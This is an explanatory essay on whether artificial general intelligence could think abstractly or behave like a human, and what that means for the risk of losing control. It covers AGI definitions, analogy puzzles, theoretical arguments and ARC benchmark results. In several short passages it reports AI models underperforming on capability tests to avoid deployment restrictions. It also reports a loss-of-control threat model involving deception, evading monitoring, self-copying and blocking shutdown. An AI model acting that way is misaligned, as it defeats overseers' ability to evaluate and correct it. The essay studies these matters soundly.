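# Whether artificial general intelligence could think abstractly and behave like a human, and what that would mean for the risk of losing control

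## What is being claimed: general intelligence, abstract thought, human-like behaviour and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult at most or all cognitive tasks, such as planning, writing, analysing data and solving problems. People disagree about whether one exists yet. A common view is that AGI would think abstractly and behave like a human, and that people might lose control of it for those reasons.

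Parts of this view are as old as the field of AI. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, in which John McCarthy and his co-authors promised to try to make machines "form abstractions and concepts". The worry about control is about as old. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The view combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and most of its terms have more than one meaning.

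### Language models, reasoning models and agents

Nearly all the recent evidence concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units, where a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Developers have the network repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

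Next, in post-training, developers show the model worked examples of the answers they want, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human raters who prefer one answer to another, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. So nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand. Because the training data is largely human writing and part of the reward is human approval, there is some reason to expect the model's outputs to resemble a person's.

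A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without the extra steps answered "sugar cube" and then forced each clue to fit. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean. The extra steps help most in mathematics, coding and science, although they can be repetitive or irrelevant.

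An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary software wrapped around the model. The harness assembles the text the model receives, carries out the tool calls the model writes, stores notes, returns the results, and repeats the process until the task is finished. Because the harness determines what the model sees, remembers and can do, any test of an agent tests the model and harness together.

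### What counts as general

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. Economic definitions are based on labour. For example, researchers have surveyed experts on when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other definitions are based on breadth of cognition. Dan Hendrycks and others, for instance, score a system against a well-educated adult across the range of human mental abilities. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, rather than how well it performs.

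The same machine can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It applies six families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, psychometric profile or skill acquisition. The economic definitions could not settle the matter without data on machines replacing workers, and the sixth position does not allow a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and the evidence on capabilities is now dated, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight. The disagreement between them is harder to dismiss, because the definitions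 would still measure different things if models improved.

People also disagree about how intelligent a system must be to count as AGI. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that level of intelligence and generality are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the term became fashionable, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. Agüera y Arcas also complained that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

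How strong the popular claim is depends on the definition of AGI. On Chollet's definition, the claim that AGI would think abstractly is almost true by stipulation, because abstraction is useful mainly for coping quickly with unfamiliar tasks. On an economic definition it is an open question, because a system might conceivably replace many workers through broad training alone, with little ability to handle anything new. None of these definitions implies that the system would behave like a person, because they use humans to measure how much a system does or learns, not whether it does so in a human way.

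### Abstraction, in three letters

Abstraction means finding the structure that different cases share and applying it to a new case. Mitchell's example is the concept of a bridge. People who know bridges over rivers easily understand the bridge of a nose, a bridge loan or bridging the gender gap, and can use one leg to make a bridge from a couch to a coffee table. They carry over the relation, in which something joins two sides across a gap, and leave out details such as the steel and the water.

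In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised a miniature version of this, the letter-string analogy. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, according to *Synopsis of the Workshop on Humor and Cognition* (Hofstadter and Gabora, 1989), because they read the change as "replace the last letter by its successor". But "replace the last letter by d" fits the example equally well and gives ijd, and so does "replace the whole string by abd", which gives abd. Few people think of ijd, and almost nobody proposes abd. The three rules differ in how much of the first case they carry over to the second.

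Now ask what xyz changes to. The rule that worked for ijk breaks, because z has no successor, and people patch it in different ways. Hofstadter and Gabora discuss these answers:

| Answer | Reading behind it |
|---|---|
| xya | The alphabet is a circle, so a follows z |
| xyd | Fall back on the literal letter d |
| xy | Nothing follows z, so nothing takes its place |
| xyy | Reach the end of the alphabet and bounce back |
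| wyz | The alphabet is mirrored, so change the first letter, backwards |

The last answer, wyz, comes from treating abc and xyz as mirror images, because abc is at the start of the alphabet and xyz is at the end. Then a corresponds to z and c to x, and "successor" becomes "predecessor", so x changes to w. Relatively few people find this answer, but most who see the whole list agree that it is the most satisfying. Hofstadter's group barred the circular alphabet from Copycat, their analogy-making program, to force solvers past xya and towards an answer like wyz.

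A letter-string puzzle can have several defensible answers, and preferring one of them is partly a matter of taste. This makes such puzzles hard to use as a test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that when the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3, an early language model, with people on these puzzles, they relied on their own intuitions about which answer showed abstract reasoning. A solver who saw a different but reasonable pattern would be marked wrong.

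### Performance and competence

Performance is the score on a test, and competence is the general ability the test is meant to measure. A person's score is usually a good enough guide to their competence, though a student who has memorised last year's paper can score well without having that ability. The concern is more serious for a language model, because it has been trained on a large part of the internet, which may include the test questions.

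GPT-3 reached human-level accuracy on letter-string problems in the 2023 comparison. Other researchers then varied the problems, for example by shuffling the alphabet. If the new order begins x, l, w, j, r, q, y, f, and xlw changes to xlj, then rqy should change to rqf, by the same rule that turns ijk into ijl in the ordinary alphabet. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments by Lewis and Mitchell in which people generally coped with shuffled alphabets, while several GPT models did noticeably worse than on the ordinary one. The models also did worse on number grids when the blank moved from its usual corner, a change that made little difference to people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) cites this work and a study by Hodel and West as evidence that the models were not robust to changes that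 left human performance unaffected.

Part of the original score probably came from familiarity with the standard alphabet and layout. This finding applies to GPT-3, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, which are now several generations old, and it can't be assumed to hold for later models without new tests. Those tests can use the same method of changing a problem's surface while keeping its structure, then checking whether the score holds.

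Scores can also understate a model's ability. A poorly designed test harness may fail to bring out an ability, and a narrow answer key may fail to credit it. Bengio and colleagues report that in some experiments, models scored below their usual level on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. In such cases, a low score is weak evidence of low competence.

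### Abstract thought and human-like behaviour are different things

Human-like behaviour means outputs or actions that resemble a person's, whatever process produces them. People easily infer abstract thought from it, because in everyday life the only things that talk are things that also think. Two old programs illustrate the difference between human-like behaviour and abstract thought.

In 1996, EQP, a theorem prover written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. A prover of this kind works almost entirely with the structure that expressions share. It takes a rule containing variables, finds expressions that match the rule's form, substitutes, and derives new equations until it reaches its target. EQP produced a list of equations, and nobody would have mistaken the program for a person.

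People supplied the axioms, so EQP arguably used structure without finding much of it. Mitchell describes a program that found more of the structure itself. Lovett and colleagues built it to solve Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver studies a grid of shapes and picks the missing one. The program compared the pictures in each of the first two rows, worked out the pattern of change that the rows had in common, and chose the answer that best continued that pattern in the third. It solved 56 of 60 problems. People had still divided the images into objects and given the program its vocabulary of possible changes. The program could not do anything else, such as hold a conversation.

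ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, is the reverse case. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped "my" for "your", and put the result into a stock question. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask them to say more about their family. The program had no representation of mothers, families or anything else, but people still confided in it. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

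Today's language models produce human-like text and also solve abstract problems, so people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. Like ELIZA's questions, a warm and fluent answer is little evidence of abstract thought.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens a user, as one early system did, is misaligned in the sense that it produces outputs no one intended, but it does not meet this definition because its developer can still change it or switch it off.

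They concentrate on active loss of control, where a system's own behaviour undermines oversight. In the passive form people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that human control wears away without any system resisting it. For the active form they list three factors:

1. The system has capabilities that could undermine human control. Candidates include long-range planning, deception, recognising that a test is under way, evading monitoring, and copying itself to new machines.
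2. It has a propensity to use them in that way.
3. People deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, through access to important infrastructure, for instance, or permission to run code and move money.

Abstract thought is relevant mainly to the first factor, since long plans in unfamiliar surroundings presumably need it. Human-likeness is not on the list, but it might still matter if models trained on human writing picked up human motives, such as a wish to go on existing. A harmful propensity can also arise without anything human-like behind it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal.

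Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems available at the time lacked these capabilities. Their judgement was based on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the models and incidents of 2026.

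### The four questions

Taken apart, the popular view contains four questions.

1. Is it possible for a machine to think abstractly?
2. Would a generally capable machine behave like a human?
3. How near is such a machine?
4. Would it raise the risk that people lose control?

Philosophical and mathematical arguments could in principle show that machine abstraction is impossible, or that a supposed barrier to it does not exist, but they cannot establish whether a particular model can think abstractly. To find that out, researchers give models and people the same unfamiliar problems. These tests measure performance, from which researchers must infer competence. Researchers also look inside the models for internal representations, which are patterns of activity that stand for something such as an object or an operation. Finding such a pattern suggests that the model uses it, but the evidence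 is much stronger if changing the pattern changes the model's answer in the expected way.

The main evidence on the second question comes from giving people and models the same choices, games or questionnaires and comparing their behaviour. A match shows that they behave similarly in those situations, but as ELIZA showed, similar behaviour does not necessarily mean that the same mechanism produces it.

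Answers to the third question draw on AI companies' announcements, measured trends and expert forecasts. All three depend on how AGI is defined, and the forecasts also depend on experts' judgement about a technology that has surprised forecasters before.

Theoretical arguments about loss of control give reasons to expect danger or safety from systems that do not yet exist, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions about goals. Controlled experiments can show that a model will deceive or resist shutdown under conditions the experimenters arranged, but not how often it would do so elsewhere. Incident records describe behaviour outside the laboratory, under conditions no experimenter arranged, but they contain only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

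## Theoretical arguments on whether a machine could think abstractly

Most people who believe that a machine could think abstractly rely, whether or not they spell it out, on an argument about the brain. It has three premises:

1. Everything a brain does, including abstract thinking, is a physical process.
2. A computer can simulate any physical process to whatever precision the job requires.
3. A program that simulated a brain precisely enough would do what the brain does, and so would think abstractly.

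If all three are true, then a program that thinks abstractly is possible, even if no one has found it yet.

The claim about simulation goes back to the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, object that nobody has proved it. That is true, but the evidence so far favours the principle. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics, at least in the sense of calculating the odds of each outcome as closely as needed, and that no experiment has revealed a law it couldn't simulate. Chaotic and quantum systems can take extremely long to compute, but they are still computable. A simulation of a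 brain presumably wouldn't have to be exact, because a brain keeps thinking through small changes in temperature and chemistry.

Critics object to the argument in different ways. Some philosophers hold that the intellect is not material, and so deny that abstract thinking is a physical process. The philosopher John Searle accepted that it is physical but denied that simulating it would amount to doing it. He compared this to simulating a rainstorm, which does not make anything wet. Other critics can accept all three premises, because the conclusion is only that a suitable program exists. The argument gives no method for finding that program, which could be neither useful nor dangerous unless someone found it.

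### A definition of intelligence that leaves humans out

In the brain argument, the human brain is the standard a machine has to match. Legg and Hutter instead tried to define intelligence for any machine. In their framework, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they were heavily biased, an intelligent player would notice after a while and change the guess. Chess or a maze could also be an environment.

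An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect in each environment, added up over all of them, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
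- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string usually has high complexity, because no short program produces it.
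- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the most likely to be right. For example, nearly everyone expects 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

Suppose there were only three environments, one with a shortest description of 2 bits and two with shortest descriptions of 3 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

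| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.25** | **0.30** |

The generalist scores higher than the specialist although it is not perfect in any environment. If it had earned 0.5 in each environment, the two would have tied. Legg and Hutter discuss a real specialist, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. It scores lower than the specialist in the table because chess takes far more than two bits to describe, so its one success gets a tiny weight. They rank it below a crude learner that only records which actions have earned rewards.

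Generality can be defined exactly without referring to people. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score especially well on their measure, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so an enormous look-up table of good moves would score as highly as an agent that chose the same moves by thinking. Legg and Hutter accept this. But a machine of realistic size couldn't store an answer for every case, so a high score would probably require abstraction.

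Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K, the length of an environment's shortest description, for every environment. The agent that would score highest, which Hutter calls AIXI, is uncomputable for the same reason, so no computer could run it. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that any practical test has to use an approximation.

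The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the formula. The choice of weights can change which agent scores higher. In the example, the weights add up to 0.5 and the generalist scores 0.30 however they are divided, but the specialist would overtake it if environment A alone had a weight above 0.30.

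Legg and Hutter say that if someone showed that no feasible machine could score above a certain limit, and people scored above it, then human thought would contain something that no computer can reproduce. They knew of no such result in 2007.

### Whether neural networks can recombine concepts

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn believed that thinking is computation and that the mind works like a classical computer, which stores symbols and rearranges them by rule. They doubted that neural networks, then newly fashionable, offered a rival account of thinking.

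Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued from a feature of thought they called systematicity. The usual example, which *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture* also uses, is that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can understand "Mary loves John". A classical computer has this ability almost automatically, because if it represents the thought with separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, it can put them in either order. The design of a neural network does not guarantee that a network trained to handle one sentence will handle the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that, because human thought always has this symmetry, the mind is not a network at the level of thoughts.

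They allowed that it might be one at a lower level, because a network can serve as the hardware for a classical computer. *Systematicity redux* presents the result as a dilemma for people who model the mind with networks. Their theory fails if the networks can't explain systematicity, but if the networks explain it by implementing symbols and rules, the theory isn't an alternative to the classical one.

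Recombination of this kind is a basic form of abstraction because the relation "x loves y" stays the same while the people in it change. If neural networks couldn't do it, developing today's language models further would not lead to abstract thought, though other kinds of machine might achieve it.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) showed 25 people 14 instructions in an invented language, each with the row of coloured circles it stood for. One word might stand for a red circle, and another might mean "three times". The participants then had to work out the circles for 10 new instructions. They gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had seen.

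The network was a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, with no symbolic machinery added. Lake and Baroni trained it on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated grammar. The rules of one puzzle were little help with the next, but the skill of working out what words mean from a few examples and combining them carried over. They then froze the weights and gave the network the same test as the people. The network from the best of ten training runs got everything right when it gave its most probable answers. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it scored 82.4%, and 77.8% on the longer ones.

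The model also made some human-looking mistakes, such as treating every word as the name of a single circle. This is poor evidence that it works as people do, because Lake and Baroni put such mistakes into its training at about the rate people make them. In separate trials on two standard benchmarks, its error rate was below 1% on some tasks, but those tasks required it to use new words and new combinations of words, not new sentence structures.

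The experiment refutes the claim that an ordinary network can't recombine concepts systematically. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a network won't necessarily do so, since this one needed training aimed at exactly that skill. According to *Explainability Through Systematicity*, the empirical challenge has lost much of its force, but there remains Fodor's theoretical argument that systematic thought must run on something built like a language. He may be right about people, but this hardly affects whether a machine could think abstractly, because a network that has learned to implement symbols is still a machine that recombines concepts.

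### The proof that learning from data is intractable

Even if a network can run the right program, training may never find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that creating a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. They still regard the idea that thinking is computation as a useful tool.

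Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Her task is to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that picks an appropriate behaviour more often than random choice would. The standard is deliberately low, since the program has to beat chance by only a small margin. Her method may also fail often, as long as neither the margin nor the chance of success shrinks too quickly as the situations get larger.

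The proof then connects her task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. The input is a source of examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked, she could run it on these examples. If it produced a program that clearly did better than chance, the perfect program would have to exist, and if it kept failing, the perfect program could not exist. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and since nobody believes that a quick solution exists, her method can't exist either.

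The argument depends on which examples a learning method must handle. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that the informal argument is about examples of human behaviour, while the formal proof requires a method that works on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. These include sources that scramble each input with a cryptographic function designed to defeat prediction. Computer scientists have known for decades that no method works on all such sources. Human behaviour is only one source, and it is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and photographs have regularities that random dots lack.

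Guerzhoy's most persuasive point is that nothing in the proof's mathematics is specific to people, so the same proof would imply that a computer can't learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Computers have been able to do that since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

To repair it, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts the argument that human behaviour must contain unlearnable parts because people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones, since human working memory is small. People who run long procedures usually write down the steps, and seeing those steps would make the procedure easier to learn.

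A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, learned to classify photographs partly because their design suits images. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language research, describes van Rooij's work and states the theorem with the qualification that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A designer who picks a network that suits the data is making such an assumption.

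Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn. It might still be intractable, and nobody has proved otherwise. But the published proof does not establish that it is intractable, and even a sound proof would apply only to human-like behaviour. A machine could think abstractly in some quite different way.

### Minds as systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith, who are strict materialists, go further than van Rooij and colleagues and hold that AGI is impossible by any method. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a living organism in a changing environment, a complex system that never settles into equilibrium and whose behaviour depends on its context. In their view, mathematics can describe such systems only in part and for limited purposes, so no program can reproduce the systems'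 behaviour.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the money grows by 5% a round, so $100 becomes about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a typical gambler wins half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, which leaves about 50 cents after 100 rounds.

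In their view, machine learning rests on a mistake like that of a gambler who trusts the average. A model's low error on its training data predicts its later performance only if later data come from the same source. Human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations unlike those of the past, so the training data are never a fair sample of what comes next.

They make a related objection to the brain argument. Simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody has these or could measure them. They also answer people who cite the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as required. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but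 not that training will find it, and it assumes that the function to be learned does not change.

These arguments count strongly against copying a brain particle by particle, which is not how anyone builds AI, but much less against machine intelligence in general. Statistical theory doesn't guarantee success in new situations, but that doesn't make success impossible. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. They also consider the brain a physical system, and evolution produced it without using a mathematical model.

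Landgrebe and Smith would reply that a trained network is still a mathematical model, however its developers produced it, and that no such model can capture a complex system as a whole. But a machine may not need a complete model of its surroundings to act well in them. People manage with very partial models of the world and of one another. To prove impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no machine could have a partial model good enough for people, and they assert this more than they argue for it.

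They predict that machines will fail if testers keep renewing their questions and keep the answers out of the training data, because the machines won't be able to handle sequences they haven't encountered. Much of their paper deals with faults in existing benchmarks, such as answers that leaked into the training data. They concede that a faulty test doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, and that models still have some success, though less, on tests designed to prevent leaks.

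### Whether behaviour can prove understanding

Searle's objection would hold however well a machine did on a test. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man uses the rulebook to match the shapes and pass out answers. A native speaker would find the answers good, but the man understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program does only what the man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside his head, and still not understand Chinese.

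Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, applies the same argument to language models. He is replying to Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Feser takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that an algorithm responds only to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meaning. The word "love" usually accompanies the concept of love, so a program that tracks words can produce what someone with the concept would write. In his view, more data makes the imitation more convincing but adds no grasp of meaning. He compares this with the tricks of the stage magicians Penn and Teller, which everyone knows aren't real magic, however good they are, because of the methods used.

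Feser is right that convincing output is not enough to show understanding, as the chatbot ELIZA demonstrated. His comparison with stage magic is weaker, because people know roughly how stage magic works and that its methods contain nothing supernatural, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which physical processes produce understanding. A neuron, too, responds only to the physical properties of what reaches it, so the same reasoning would show that brains don't understand anything unless there is more to the mind than the brain. Feser can accept that, since he holds that the human intellect is immaterial and so denies that abstract thinking is a physical process. Searle could not accept it, because he maintained that brains produce understanding through their biology, though he left it to biologists to find out how.

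Many of their opponents are functionalists, who believe that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) identifies this assumption behind the claim that AGI has already arrived. Others treat understanding as a matter of degree. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues hold that language models appear to have some understanding of language, a possibility that Feser's argument rules out.

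The risk of losing control doesn't depend on who is right about whether a machine could think abstractly. A system could have the capability, propensity and opportunity that Bengio and colleagues list without understanding anything. If an agent copies itself to an outside server, the copy exists whether or not the agent understands what a server is. If it blocks an attempt to switch it off, its operators have the same problem whether it wanted to keep running or only simulated wanting to. Feser's argument gives no reason to think the risk is lower, because it sets no limit on how good the simulation can become.

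Legg and Hutter gave Searle much the same answer. If the room performs exactly as a Chinese speaker would, they wrote, its lack of understanding is of no practical concern. If understanding does affect performance, the difference will show up in a broad enough measure of performance. A machine without understanding might, for example, make plans that fail in unfamiliar surroundings. Such failures would make it less dangerous, and researchers could discover them by giving the machine unfamiliar problems.

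## Tests of abstract reasoning against human baselines

In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Skill alone doesn't count as intelligence on this definition, because a developer can often produce it by building knowledge into a program or training it on enough examples. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a game equally well, but one needs ten rounds of practice and the other ten million. Chollet's definition makes the first far more intelligent. The look-up table that could do well on Legg and Hutter's measure would not count as intelligent, because it hasn't acquired any skills.

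To measure this, a tester needs tasks that solvers haven't practised and that require only knowledge everyone has. Chollet tried to do this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles assume a little core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting, and simple spatial relations.

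One puzzle in this format shows several coloured objects, then the same grid without the top object and the bottom one. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and others gave it to three reasoning models in the experiments behind *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The models proposed three different rules:

- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4: remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep everything between them.
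- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro: sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two.
- OpenAI's o3: remove every shape of the smallest size.

Claude gave the same rule as a person. Gemini's rule also fits all the demonstrations, but it produced a wrong answer on the new grid. o3's rule doesn't fit all the demonstrations. Gemini could sort by colour because the models received the grids as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. Each answer comes from one run, and the same model often gave a different kind of rule when the researchers ran it again.

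### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

For several years, programs did badly on Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 for any program that solved more than 85% of 100 hidden puzzles, and the best entry solved about 54%. Soon afterwards Chollet and his colleagues tested an early version of o3 on another 100 hidden puzzles. It solved 76% at low reasoning effort and 88% at high. The average person had solved 64% of a somewhat easier public set, so o3 was clearly ahead.

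ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but more complex rules. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Models at first scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released late in 2025, solved about 79% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at medium effort but only about 23% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

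Keeping the test puzzles secret is difficult because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to score a commercial model. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, the 120 puzzles used for interim leaderboard scores therefore carry some risk of leaking. Developers have already trained models on the training puzzles, which are public.

### How people do on the puzzles

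The 64% figure for people averages results across puzzles of very different difficulty and people of very different ability. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people CogARC, a set of 75 puzzles adapted from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, and recorded every edit participants made. A supervised group of 40 solved 89.5% of the puzzles within three attempts. An online group of 220 solved 80.1%, with individual scores from 13.7% to 100%. The online average is slightly inflated because the researchers excluded 13 people who solved ten or fewer puzzles.

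The puzzles varied just as much in difficulty. In the online group, 98.4% of people solved the easiest one at the first attempt and 12.3% solved the hardest. The human baseline also depends on how many attempts people get. Ahn and colleagues cite an earlier large study, H-ARC, in which people solved 59.9% of the training puzzles at the first attempt and 76.2% within three. A model that scored 70% would be above the human baseline for one attempt but below the baseline for three.

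As the session went on, people started drawing their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. Practice on earlier puzzles apparently didn't help them find the rules of later ones. This is some evidence that the puzzles measure what Chollet intended, at least in people, although tiredness may have hidden a small gain from practice.

People also made the same mistakes as one another. In one puzzle, the solver had to find any connected group of fewer than three same-coloured tiles and turn it green. Many people instead recoloured all the tiles of one colour, such as blue. Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025) modelled such mistakes with small neural networks in *From Priors to Predictions*. They gave each network a different assumption about what counts as a unit: a single tile, a connected region, or everything of one colour. A network that treated connected regions as units could learn the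 correct rule from the puzzle's few examples. Networks with unsuitable assumptions made errors that could closely resemble the human ones. So someone who gets a puzzle wrong may still have abstracted a rule from it, even if it was the wrong rule.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also get the right answer from a poor rule. To find out how often this happens, Beger, Mitchell and their co-authors asked models for the rule as well as the finished grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 tasks meant to be easy for people, with 30 tasks for each of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different.

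They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the grids as text and as images, and with and without Python, a programming language the models could use as a tool. The human results came from a 2023 study in which people saw images. Everyone had one attempt. These are the percentages of correct grids, with the models at medium effort:

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
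|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

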